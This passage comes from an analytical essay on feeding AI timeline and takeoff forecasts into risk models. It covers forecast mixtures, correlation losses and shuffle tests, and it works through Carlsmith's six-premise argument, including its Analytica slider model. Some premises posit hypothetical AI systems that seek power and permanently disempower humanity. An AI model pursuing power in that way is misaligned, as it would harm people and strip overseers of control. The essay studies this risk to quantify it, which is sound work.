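The wording of a milestone can also change its forecast date by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look far too late. Prediction markets probably give dates that are too early, because they need questions that somebody can settle and so use narrower definitions of AGI that are easier to meet.

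This last point comes from an April review of AGI forecasting methods by Sarma and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review and the researchers checked it. It synthesises existing work and doesn't offer its own forecast. It usefully distinguishes between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A takeover network should probably use the date when the capability first exists, since AI can be dangerous before many people use it. A network about unemployment needs the date when the capability affects society.

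In 2023, participants in a workshop on a risk model built from Carlsmith's argument objected that AGI forecasts do not transfer easily to APS systems. They thought researchers understood APS systems less well than AGI and had less reliable forecasts of them. An AI that matched people at every task requiring less than a minute of thought might count as AGI under some definitions but have almost none of the abilities of an APS system. Forecasters also disagreed about the order of the milestones. Kokotajlo had argued that APS systems would probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, expected AGI first.

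Lonnie Chrisman, who had helped build the risk model, replied that AGI was the worse of the two concepts. He thought that a system with exactly the full range of human abilities would never exist, and that a catastrophe would not require one. He also found the definition of APS too vague, but closer to what matters for risk. The workshop's organiser answered that he had used "AGI" to mean the measurable stand-ins that forecasts use, such as AI that can imitate the writing of any human expert. He agreed that getting from such a system to a takeover requires many further assumptions.

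These positions are compatible, because measurable stand-ins make AGI easier to forecast but leave out some of what makes AI dangerous. A modeller who imports an AGI date therefore has to add a step linking the AGI that was forecast to the dangerous AI in the risk model. Carlsmith gave about a 65% chance that APS systems would become possible and affordable by 2070. He listed Cotra's figure of more than 65% for transformative AI by the same year among his evidence, but did not set out a conversion between the two.

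### Bridging two milestones with a lag

A modeller can convert a forecast date for one milestone into a forecast date for another by adding a lag with its own probability distribution. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034, and APS systems follow either one or five years later, with equal probability. If the lag is unrelated to the arrival date, APS systems arrive in 2029, 2033, 2035 or 2039, with a 25% chance of each. If the short lag always goes with the early date, they arrive in 2029 or 2039, with a 50% chance of each. The average is 2034 in both cases, but the chance that APS systems arrive before 2030 rises from 25% in the first case to 50% in the second.

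The second case may be closer to the truth, because this lag includes part of the takeoff period. If takeoff tends to be faster when arrival is earlier, as in the Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model, the lag will tend to be shorter too.

A modeller could keep this dependence by tying the lag to a later milestone in the same simulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also forecasts when Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive, and such an AI would very likely have the capabilities that Carlsmith requires. APS systems might arrive between the Automated Coder and that milestone, so the lag could be expressed as a fraction of the interval. If the fraction is one half, the lag is six months in a simulation where the interval is one year, and three years where it is six years. Nobody has measured the fraction, so it needs a wide distribution, including negative values if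 APS systems might come before the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project also describes its translation from AI research ability to general ability as very rough, so the lag would be very rough too.

The lag from capability to widespread use is harder to tie to takeoff. Whole sectors of US manufacturing became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable AI might shorten the lag by helping to deploy itself. But passing laws and building factories would probably speed up less than AI research. A model that shrinks the deployment lag in proportion to takeoff duration would miss the possibility that, in a fast takeoff, AI could become superhuman while most organisations still use much weaker systems.

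### Conditions behind the numbers

Many forecasts stop at a cut-off year, and a common error is to sample only arrivals before that year. For example, Atkinson pooled the forecasts in Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline models and got a 59% chance of AGI by 2050 and 89% by 2100, though these dates are now old. Sampling only arrivals before 2100 in effect divides every probability by 0.89, which raises the chance of AGI by 2050 to 66%. Giving the arrival node an extra state, "not by 2100", for the remaining 11% avoids the error. Atkinson also fitted each forecast with a type of smooth curve that eventually reaches 100%, which leaves no chance that AGI never arrives. A modeller who thinks it might never arrive has to add that probability separately.

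Forecasts of takeoff duration are conditional on takeoff happening. In the toy model from the first section, half of all cases have a one-year takeoff, but among the three cases in which AI arrives within five years, two (67%) do. A network that estimates risk over the next five years should use the 67%, together with the 25% chance that AI doesn't arrive in that time. Davidson's takeoff percentiles cover runs that reach full automation by 2100, so the durations are probably too long for a network with an earlier cut-off.

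Another condition is whether anyone slows AI down. The AI Futures Project's current forecasts assume that nobody does, so a modeller can add a node for regulation without counting the same delay twice. It is hard to know how much delay its forecasts before August already included, because the documentation implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns while some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

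Races between companies can also lead to double counting. Suppose a race has a 50% chance of happening, and AI arrives in 2029 with a race and in 2033 without one. A forecaster who considers both possibilities gives an average date of 2031. If a modeller then treats 2031 as the date without a race and adds a race node that brings arrival forward by four years, the network gives 2027 with a race and 2031 without one. Its average is 2029, which is two years too early, and the forecaster had ruled out 2027.

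A node for a government project can cause the same error. The AI Futures Model uses the growth of the leading project's computing power as an input, and a government that merged several companies' chips would increase that growth. If the forecaster has already allowed for such a merger, a separate node counts it again. Ideally, the modeller would rerun the timeline model for each state of the node. If only an average forecast is available, the modeller can at least choose dates with and without the project whose weighted average matches that forecast.

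A less obvious overlap involves the first two premises of Carlsmith's argument, that APS systems will become possible and affordable and that there will be strong incentives to build them. Cotra's date, when someone can first afford the training, fits the first premise on affordability. A forecast of when companies will have built such systems also takes their incentives into account, so multiplying it by the probability of the second premise would reduce the estimated risk twice for the same reason.

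### Combining models that disagree

Suppose two models are left after these checks. Model A forecasts arrival in 2028 and a one-year takeoff, while model B forecasts arrival in 2045 and a six-year takeoff. Both models are invented, and for simplicity neither has any uncertainty. Averaging them gives arrival in 2036.5 and a takeoff of 3.5 years, which neither model forecasts. Someone planning for 2036.5 would expect to have about a decade to prepare, but under model A they would have less than two years.

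A mixture keeps both forecasts and gives each a probability. If the models are equally credible, the modeller can flip a coin for each draw and take both the arrival and takeoff values from the chosen model. Flipping separate coins for arrival and takeoff gives a different result, because it can pair one model's arrival value with the other's takeoff value.

| Arrival and takeoff | One coin flip | Two coin flips |
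|---|---|---|
| 2028 and one year | 50% | 25% |
| 2028 and six years | 0% | 25% |
| 2045 and one year | 0% | 25% |
| 2045 and six years | 50% | 25% |

If separate coin flips choose the model for arrival date and the model for takeoff duration, half of the draws combine a date from one model with a duration from the other. In a risk network, the modeller can prevent this by adding a node for which model each draw comes from, with arrows to both arrival date and takeoff duration.

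Real models have many draws each, so the modeller stores the label as an extra column and keeps the values in each row together. The covariance of arrival date T and takeoff duration D, which measures how far they vary together, then has two parts:

Cov(T, D) = Σ wᵢ Covᵢ(T, D) + Σ wᵢ (tᵢ − t)(dᵢ − d).

Here wᵢ is the weight of model i, tᵢ and dᵢ are its average arrival date and takeoff duration, and t and d are the averages for the whole mixture. The first part is the covariance within the models, and the second comes from the differences between their averages. Suppose that within each model, arrival date has a standard deviation of four years, takeoff duration has a standard deviation of one year, and the two are uncorrelated. The mixture still has a correlation of about 0.84 between them, because model A has an earlier average arrival and a shorter average takeoff than model B.

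This correlation reflects uncertainty about which model is right, not an effect of arrival date on takeoff. If a government delayed arrival by a year, model B would not become more likely to be right. The modeller should therefore not replace the label with an arrow from arrival date to takeoff duration.

With the label, evidence about one output also changes the other. If AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2029, the probability of model A falls to zero and the network predicts a six-year takeoff. That makes sense only if the assumptions that led to the wrong date also produced the short takeoff. Tadepalli's objection to the November forecasts gives some reason to doubt this, since evidence about automated AI research may reveal little about later bottlenecks. A modeller who shares this doubt could use two labels, one for arrival and one for takeoff, and choose how often they agree. If they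 agree 80% of the time, the four rows of the table become 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%.

If a model gives no takeoff duration, as with METR's simpler model, the modeller can sample one from another model's draws with similar arrival dates. This would preserve at least some of the dependence between arrival date and takeoff duration.

### When averaging makes sense

Epidemiologists often have to combine forecasts that they cannot yet check. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods. A mixture averages the probabilities the models give to each value, while quantile averaging averages the values they give at each percentile. In one example, the forecasts are normal distributions with means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. Quantile averaging produces a single peak at 110 with a standard deviation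 of 7.5. The mixture has the same mean but two peaks, and its standard deviation is about 12.7 because it includes the difference between the two means. According to *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, quantile averaging assumes that this difference is sampling error and cancels it out.

Howerton and colleagues argue that a mixture is appropriate if each model describes a possible future, and quantile averaging if the models are noisy estimates of the same distribution. Models A and B disagree about how AI will develop, so a mixture suits them better. Quantile averaging would be easier to defend for two teams that ran the same model with slightly different readings of the same data. Even then, quantile averaging works on one variable at a time, so the modeller would still have to decide which averaged takeoffs go with which averaged dates.

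*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof that mixing well-calibrated forecasts gives a distribution that is too wide. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, also describes work in which quantile averaging performed better than mixtures. But if the individual forecasts are overconfident, the extra width of a mixture can improve calibration. AI timeline forecasts may well be overconfident. The acceleration that METR reported in November surprised the AI Futures Project's forecasters, though this is only one case.

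Atkinson used another method, the geometric mean of the odds. If one model gives AGI by some year a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the pooled probability is about 9%. A mixture gives 25.5%. The main drawback for a risk network is that pooling the odds produces a single curve for arrival dates, without draws that link each date to a takeoff. A modeller who prefers the pooled curve could reweight the labelled draws to match it, as Halstead did with the AI Futures Model's simulations.

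### Choosing weights, or reporting models separately

Weather forecasters usually estimate a mixture's weights from past forecasts and outcomes. AI forecasters can't do the same, because the field has no resolved AGI forecasts. Some may never be testable, because if governments slow AI development, nobody will be able to check a forecast of what would have happened at full speed. Howerton and colleagues report that equal weights are surprisingly robust in many applications, which makes them a reasonable default.

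Equal weights can still mislead when models share assumptions. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, sets the training requirement by the same method as biological anchors and the Full Takeoff Model. If those three models and METR's simpler model each get a quarter of the weight, 75% of the total weight depends on comparisons with the brain. Giving half of the weight to the three brain-based models together and half to METR's would avoid counting the shared method three times.

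Modellers can also update the weights as evidence comes in. Jackson and colleagues point to Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by how well they have predicted and has worked well for weather. In the simplest version, the modeller multiplies each model's initial weight by the probability it gave to what then happened, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, suppose models A and B start with equal weights, and a speed-up occurs that A had given a 30% chance and B had given 5%. Their new weights would be 86% and 14%.

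Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but AI forecasters have few outcomes to learn from. One observation could shift most of the weight to a model that is still wrong, but less wrong than the alternative. In the example, the chance of a one-year takeoff also rises from 50% to 86%, although nobody has observed a takeoff.

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers against simply averaging forecasts as if they were independent data points, and prefer to ask which view of technological change lies behind each one. "Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, while "paradigm shift advocates" think that further breakthroughs are needed. "Economic skeptics" expect slow economic change regardless of when AGI arrives. A network would need separate nodes for the arrival of AGI and for its economic effects, because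 someone can expect AGI soon and still be an economic skeptic.

Reporting each model's result separately also shows where their disagreement matters. Suppose the network gives a 35% chance of catastrophe under model A and 10% under model B. With equal weights, the combined risk is 22.5%. A regulator whose highest acceptable risk is 20% would want to know that the risk exceeds that limit only under model A. As Jackson and colleagues note, models can also give different estimates of a risk but the same answer about which measures reduce it most. A regulator choosing between those measures may not need to decide how to weight the models.

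Separate results are less helpful when a decision depends on which model is right, because the decision-maker has to weigh the models anyway. If the network includes a model label, the modeller can report both separate and combined results. Fixing the label gives the risk under one model, and using the weights gives the combined risk. If the modeller publishes the weights, readers can substitute their own. For example, a reader who gives model A a weight of 86% would get a combined risk of 31.5%.

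## What is lost when a joint distribution is simplified: a worked example

After choosing a forecast, a modeller has to decide whether to pass whole draws, separate distributions or single numbers to the risk network. The example in this section uses invented numbers. It has only two inputs, so the effect of each choice on the estimated risk is easy to calculate by hand.

AGI is either easy or hard to build, with equal probability. If it is easy, it arrives in 5 years and takeoff lasts 1 year. If it is hard, it arrives in 25 years and takeoff lasts 5 years. A catastrophe requires two failures: safety methods are not ready when AGI arrives, and people cannot correct errors in time during takeoff. With T as the number of years until arrival and S as the takeoff duration in years, the chances of these failures are

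x = 0.5^(T/10) and y = 0.5^(S/2).

The first chance, x, halves with every ten years before arrival, and the second, y, halves with every two years of takeoff. Given T and S, the failures are independent, so the chance of catastrophe is xy.

If AGI is easy, x and y are both 70.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If it is hard, both are 17.7% and the chance is 3.1%. The average chance is 26.6%, which is the correct answer in this example and the one a network computes from the joint distribution.

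If the modeller has only the two marginal distributions and treats arrival and takeoff as independent, all four combinations have the same probability, including two that cannot happen.

| Arrival | Takeoff duration | Chance of catastrophe | Probability in the joint distribution | Probability with independent marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |
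| 25 years | 1 year | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |
| 25 years | 5 years | 3.1% | 50% | 25% |

The average is now 19.5%. If the modeller imports only the means (15 years and 3 years), x and y are both 35.4% and the estimated risk is 12.5%, less than half the correct figure.

### Correlation and curvature

The drop from 26.6% to 19.5% comes from losing the correlation. For any two variables, the average of their product is

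E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E means the average and cov is the covariance. Here x and y both average 44.2%, and multiplying these averages gives 19.5%. If AGI is easy, both are 26.5 percentage points above average, and if it is hard, both are 26.5 points below. The covariance is therefore 0.265 × 0.265, or 7.0 percentage points of risk, and independent marginals leave it out.

The further drop to 12.5% comes from losing the spread. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average:

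E[f(T)] ≥ f(E[T]).

Each extra year before arrival lowers the chance that safety methods are not ready by less than the previous year did, so the chance is convex in the arrival date. It averages 44.2% over the two dates but is only 35.4% at the average date. Using the average takeoff duration causes the same kind of underestimate, and together the two underestimates lower the estimated risk by another 7.0 points. This loss equals the earlier one only because the example is symmetrical.

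A standard approximation shows what determines the size of the second loss:

E[f(T)] ≈ f(E[T]) + ½ f″(E[T]) × Var(T).

Here f″ measures how sharply the curve bends, and Var(T) is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The approximation gives a 43.8% chance that safety methods are not ready, close to the exact 44.2%. Because variance depends on squared distances, the loss shrinks quickly as forecasts become more precise. If the possible arrival times were 10 and 20 years, the loss in x would be about a quarter as large.

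Either loss can also raise the estimated risk. When a curve bends the other way, the average of the function is below the function of the average. In an example from *Performance in a variable world*, an organism whose temperature alternates between 21°C and 31°C performs worse on average than it would at a constant 26°C. The effect of correlation also depends on how the network combines the failures. If either failure were enough for a catastrophe, the risk would be x + y − xy. The joint distribution would then give 61.8% and independent marginals 68.9%, so ignoring the correlation would overstate the risk.

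### A point estimate that is right by accident

Now suppose that early arrival always goes with the long takeoff and late arrival with the short one. Kokotajlo's argument that late arrival would make takeoff extremely fast, because computing power would have been stockpiled, suggests a correlation in this direction. The marginal distributions and the means stay the same, but the correct risk is now 12.5%, which equals the risk calculated from the means.

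This happens because the risk can be written as 0.5^(T/10 + S/2), where the exponent is the number of times the risk halves. With the perfect negative correlation, that number is three in both cases and at the means. In the original example, it is one if AGI is easy and five if AGI is hard. The average is still three, but a single halving leaves a 50% risk, which the low risk in the other case does not offset.

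For any correlation r between arrival date and takeoff duration, the risk in this example is 19.5% + 7.0% × r. A correlation of 0.5 would give 23.0%. The point estimate of 12.5% is correct only if r is −1, because the errors from ignoring the spread and ignoring the correlation then cancel. A modeller who saw the point estimate match the full calculation then could wrongly conclude that the simplification is generally safe. In Davidson's model the correlation is positive, so both errors would understate the risk in a network like this one.

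Medians can produce larger errors than means. If the chance that AGI is easy were 60%, the medians would be 5 years and 1 year, and a network using them would give a 50% risk when the correct figure is 31.3%. If the chance were 40%, the medians would give 3.1% when the correct figure is 21.9%. Having only two cases exaggerates the jump, but a mixture of two models that strongly disagree can behave similarly.

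### Comparing two policies

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. The first speeds up safety research, so that the chance of not being ready halves every five years instead of every ten. The second lengthens takeoff by two years, whether AGI is easy or hard.

| Policy | Joint distribution | Independent marginals | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.6% | 19.5% | 12.5% |
| Faster safety research | 18.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% |
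| Longer takeoff | 13.3% | 9.8% | 6.25% |

At the means, faster research looks better. Under the joint distribution, lengthening takeoff is better by nearly five percentage points.

Faster research needs time to reduce risk. Over 15 years it adds one and a half halvings of risk, while the longer takeoff adds one. Faster research is the better policy if AGI takes more than ten years, and the mean arrival date is later than that. But the easy case, in which AGI arrives in 5 years, accounts for 94% of the total risk. In that case faster research adds only half a halving, which reduces the risk from 50% to 35%, while the longer takeoff reduces it to 25%. The longer takeoff therefore reduces total risk more.

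Independent marginals also favour the longer takeoff, so the ranking reverses in this example because the means leave out the spread. The correlation matters when the choice is closer. To match faster research, a policy would have to lengthen takeoff by 3 years under the means, about 1.5 years under independent marginals, and about 1.1 years under the joint distribution. If the government could lengthen takeoff by only 1.25 years, ignoring the correlation would lead it to wrongly choose faster research.

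The formula assumes that a longer takeoff always helps. In Gan's model, a longer takeoff can also do harm, because each month spent at a risky level of capability adds danger. A network that included this effect could rank the policies differently.

### When simplifying is harmless

Importing only the means gives the correct average risk if risk is a linear function of the inputs. If risk were a − bT − cS, its average would be a − bE[T] − cE[S], whatever the spread or correlation. But the network multiplies the failure probabilities, so the means can give the wrong average even if each probability is linear on its own. If straight lines connected the same end points in the example, the means would give 19.5%, but the joint distribution would still give 26.6%.

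Importing separate marginals is harmless if arrival date and takeoff duration have no shared influence and neither affects the other. It is also harmless if the result is the sum of one part that depends only on the date and another that depends only on the duration. A network that adds the expected damage from two unrelated harms might meet this second condition.

Replacing uncertainty about a probability with its average is often harmless too. If half of experts put some conditional probability at 20% and half at 60%, using 40% gives the same average risk, because the risk is linear in that probability. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that describing such uncertainty often has no value for the decision. But if the experts who are pessimistic about one step are also pessimistic about the next, averaging each step separately understates the risk, because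 the covariance between their answers makes the average of the product higher than the product of the averages.

Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, derived expressions to help analysts decide when they can ignore linear correlations between normal or lognormal inputs. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, complain that others have applied this work far beyond its scope. The original work concerned the averages of simple functions, whereas many risk models are nonlinear and their users care most about extreme outcomes. In the example, treating the marginals as independent halves the probability of the most dangerous case, from 50% to 25%, a much larger relative error than the one in the average.

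Modelling the correlation may still not be the best use of effort. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, found that the choice of input distributions probably affects the risk more than including or leaving out correlations. In the example, raising the chance that AGI is easy from 50% to 65% adds 7.0 points to the risk, the same amount that ignoring the correlation removes. Timeline forecasters have recently revised their views by more than that, so a modeller with an old joint distribution could easily do worse than one with current marginals.

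### The shuffle test and the centre test

A modeller can check any network for both losses if the draws are available. The modeller first runs the network on the draws with each row intact. For the shuffle test, they randomly reorder only the takeoff column and run the network again. Both marginal distributions stay the same, so any change in the result beyond random noise comes from the link between the inputs. Repeating the shuffle several times shows how large the noise is.

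For the centre test, the modeller replaces every date with one central value and every takeoff with another. These values should be means or medians, whichever the network would otherwise have used. Comparing the result with that of the shuffled test isolates the effect of the spread.

In the example, shuffling lowers the risk from 26.6% to 19.5%, and centring then lowers it to 12.5%. Shuffling first separates the effect of losing correlation from the effect of losing spread. If the modeller skipped the shuffle and replaced only the dates with their mean, the risk would fall from 26.6% to 15.6%, but this drop would combine both effects, because a constant cannot correlate with anything.

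Natural hazard researchers use a similar comparison. *Global hotspots for the occurrence of compound events* divides the observed probability of two hazards occurring together by the probability expected if they were independent. High ratios for wind and hail in North America suggest a common cause, such as severe storms. In the example, the ratio for the two failures is 26.6 to 19.5, or 1.36.

Shuffling is also safer than checking the correlation coefficient and ignoring the dependence if the coefficient is small. Zero correlation does not imply independence in general, although Ferson and colleagues show that it does when each input has two equally likely values. They also consider two quantities that are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. If the two are independent, the chance that their sum is below 14 is about 12%. If we know only that their correlation is zero,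 that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

A modeller who has only the marginals can't run the shuffle test, but can find out how much dependence might change the result. Sorting both columns from smallest to largest pairs early dates with short takeoffs, and reversing one column pairs early dates with long takeoffs. In the example, these two pairings give 26.6% and 12.5%, and every other pairing of the same values gives a result within that range. Ferson and colleagues recommend making no assumption about dependence unless there is evidence for one. They apply this to a pressure tank, whose risk of rupturing is about 3.5 in 100,000 per use if all the parts fail independently. With no assumption about dependence, the risk could be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100,000.

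*Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model* (Thom, 2022) applied something close to the centre test to a common type of health economics model. It simulated patients who could be healthy, suffering from a side effect or dead, and compared two treatments in 10,000 scenarios. Using average inputs instead of full distributions changed the estimated net benefit by only about £7 on average, out of roughly £6,000. But when neither treatment was both cheaper and more effective, the two methods led to different treatment choices in 2–7% of scenarios. The article originally reported far larger differences. Thom's 2022 correction traced them to a coding error and withdrew the advice to always use full distributions.

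Thom's inputs were uncorrelated, so the study provides no evidence about the shuffle test. It is still decent evidence that centring can be harmless in a mildly curved model. Larger gaps occur in practice. Thom cites an official British evaluation of the drug rivaroxaban, which estimated that an additional year of healthy life cost £16,602 using average inputs and £8,138 using full distributions.

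### The expected value of including uncertainty

A large error in the risk estimate may not affect the decision. Max Henrion proposed the expected value of including uncertainty, which measures how much the decision improves when uncertainty is included. *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, a chapter in Morgan and Henrion's *Uncertainty* (1990), presents decision analysis as a practical way to follow Socrates in recognising the limits of one's own knowledge.

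To calculate the measure, the modeller finds the policy that looks best at the point estimate and the policy that is best under the full distribution, then evaluates both under the full distribution and takes the difference. In the example, faster research looks best at the means but leaves an 18.0% risk under the full distribution, while the best policy leaves 13.3%. Including uncertainty therefore lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. The calculation does not use the 4.4% risk estimated for faster research at the means. If the same policy had been best in both cases, the measure would be zero, however wrong the point estimate was about the level of risk.

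The better-known expected value of perfect information measures the benefit of learning the truth before choosing. A government that knew AGI was easy would lengthen takeoff, and one that knew it was hard would speed up research. The average risk would then be 12.8%, only 0.5 percentage points lower than without that knowledge. In this example, taking the uncertainty into account is far more useful than resolving it.

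The two measures can also differ in real planning problems. In *A Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Framework for Environmentally Sensitive Oil Spill Response* (2025), including uncertainty improved the plan's score by 35%, and perfect information would have added nothing. In *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025), including uncertainty and having perfect information were worth almost the same. Expected profit was $4.27 million when planners ignored uncertainty, $4.39 million when they included it and $4.50 million with perfect information.

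Riepin, Möbius and Müsgens (2020), in *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems*, calculated the same measure, which they called the "expected cost of ignoring uncertainty", for investment in European power stations. Planning for the average of three scenarios cost €1.1 billion more than planning for all three, or 11% of the investment. They then made one input uncertain at a time. Ignoring uncertainty about electricity demand cost €675 million, but ignoring it for gas demand cost only €0.4 million, because Europe's gas network could cope with all three scenarios. A modeller with limited time could run the same comparison on a risk network to find which inputs need a full distribution.

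The measure can never be negative because it is calculated as if the full distribution were correct, which is a strong assumption for AI timelines. A modeller can test whether the assumption affects the preferred policy by changing the probabilities. In the example, lengthening takeoff is still the better policy unless the chance that AGI is easy falls below about 9%.

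## Entering a single probability of arrival by a fixed date

Risk models most commonly include a timeline forecast as a single probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed year. This probability doesn't show when the milestone is likely to arrive within that period, which may or may not matter depending on the rest of the model.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI uses a single probability that APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware AI systems) will arrive by 2070. People dispute the definition of these systems. All six premises of the argument share the 2070 deadline, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier premises are true.

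| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
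| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which he rounded to 5% in 2021. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but later models still start from the original six numbers.

Nuclear engineers have long estimated risks in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues describe how the 1975 Reactor Safety Study split a reactor accident into smaller events and gave each a probability. They warn that this approach assumes analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for AI than for a reactor.

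The whole timeline forecast enters through the first premise, and Carlsmith invites readers with different forecasts to substitute their own number. Dividing the total risk of 5.1% by the first premise's 65% gives 7.9%, which is the risk if APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2070 and the other five numbers stay the same. No forecast, however early, can raise the total above that. Readers who are certain of feasibility by 2070 get 7.9% whether they expect APS systems in 2028 or 2068.

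This ceiling matters more now than it did in 2021 because current forecasts place most of the probability well before 2070. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder gave only a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. If we ignore the difference between an Automated Coder and an APS system, entering 90% gives a risk of 7.1%, only two points above Carlsmith's figure. The result would have been the same if Lifland's median had been 2045 instead of 2030, with the same 10% chance of arrival after October 2070.

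Carlsmith's reasons for his other numbers suggest that several of them depend on when AI arrives. He gives the third premise no more than 40% partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress" on the problem, which is a much weaker reason if AI arrives in five years. On the fifth premise, he is especially doubtful that damage would grow into full disempowerment if takeoff is slow, and in Davidson's model slow takeoffs tend to come with late arrivals. The arrival date also determines how long APS systems have to disempower humanity before the 2070 deadline, which is 40 years if they arrive in 2030 but only two if they arrive in 2068.

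Carlsmith knew that people may underestimate how correlated the premises are, because it is hard to imagine having learned that all the earlier ones are true. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He doubted that this removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) raises a related problem with another "linear" model of AI risk. It argues that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give catastrophe a higher probability than might first seem right, because the model's layers are structurally related.

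Some versions of the argument don't set a fixed date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces "by 2070" with "the not-too-distant future". This avoids an arbitrary year, but a modeller must then decide which years count before taking the probability from a timeline forecast.

### The argument as six sliders

In 2023, Martin, Chrisman and Englander used Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams, to turn Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model as part of the MTAIR project. The front page has six sliders, one for each premise. Users pick a time frame before setting the sliders, but the time frame is not an input to the calculation. Someone who switches from 2070 to 2040 has to work out which of the six probabilities should change and move those sliders by hand.

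Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, had asked several reviewers for their own probabilities. The reviewers disagreed widely, and their median estimate of the total risk was 9.15%. The model represents this disagreement by fitting a second-order distribution to the answers for each premise. It uses a logit-normal distribution, which means that the logit of the probability p,

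logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

follows a normal bell curve. This keeps every sampled probability between 0 and 1. The user chooses the middle of each distribution, for example Carlsmith's own number, and the reviewers' disagreement sets the width. For the timeline premise the distribution is almost flat, so the reviewers' answers offered little guidance on whether APS systems would be feasible in time. For the last premise it is concentrated near 100%.

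The model then samples the six probabilities independently and multiplies them. Its builders wrote that the covariances are probably not zero, but the model cannot represent them. One draw can therefore combine a very confident answer about timelines with an optimistic answer about alignment, even if no reviewer held both views.

The model samples the probability of each premise independently, which ignores any tendency for reviewers who give a high number for one premise to give high numbers for others. This is a separate matter from Carlsmith's use of conditional probabilities. His 40% for the third premise already assumes that the first two are true.

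### Why the median risk falls

In the Analytica model, Carlsmith's numbers give a risk of 5% when there is no second-order uncertainty about the six premises. As that uncertainty grows for all six, the median risk falls to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes.

Suppose a model calculates risk by multiplying the probabilities of two premises. If each probability is 50%, the risk is 25%. Now suppose that the right number for each premise is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 9%. The product is high only if both factors are high, so three of the four combinations give a low risk and one gives a very high risk.

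Stating the same argument in terms of survival reverses the effect. Suppose humanity survives only if two things go right, each with a 50% probability. The risk of catastrophe is then 75%. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the chance of survival is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, and the median risk rises to 91%. The mean is again unchanged, at 75%. Greater uncertainty can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the median moves because of how the modeller framed the argument.

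Most decisions about risk depend on the mean. In the first example, someone who doesn't know which of the four cases is true should consider a catastrophe 25% likely. If 100 planets were split equally among the four cases, about 25 would suffer a catastrophe, even though the median risk across the planets was 9%. The mean in the Analytica model falls very slightly, but only because the model holds the median of each input fixed as it widens the distribution. Its builders report that the mean doesn't fall if the inputs' means are held fixed instead.

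The mean is this stable only because the model treats the premises as independent. If the two premises in the example were either both 10% or both 90%, the mean risk would be 41%.

Some questions are about the lower end of a distribution. For example, the chance that humans are alone in the galaxy is the chance that the number of other civilisations is below one. That number is a product of several very uncertain factors, so accounting for the uncertainty raises the probability that there are none. The probability of an AI catastrophe is different because it is already an average over everything the estimator is unsure about.

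### Bates's low estimate

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates nevertheless used the skewed distribution to argue for a much lower risk. Bates, who posts online as Froolow, surveyed people interested in AI risk and sampled their answers in a version of Carlsmith's model. The main result was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and Bates thought it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%.

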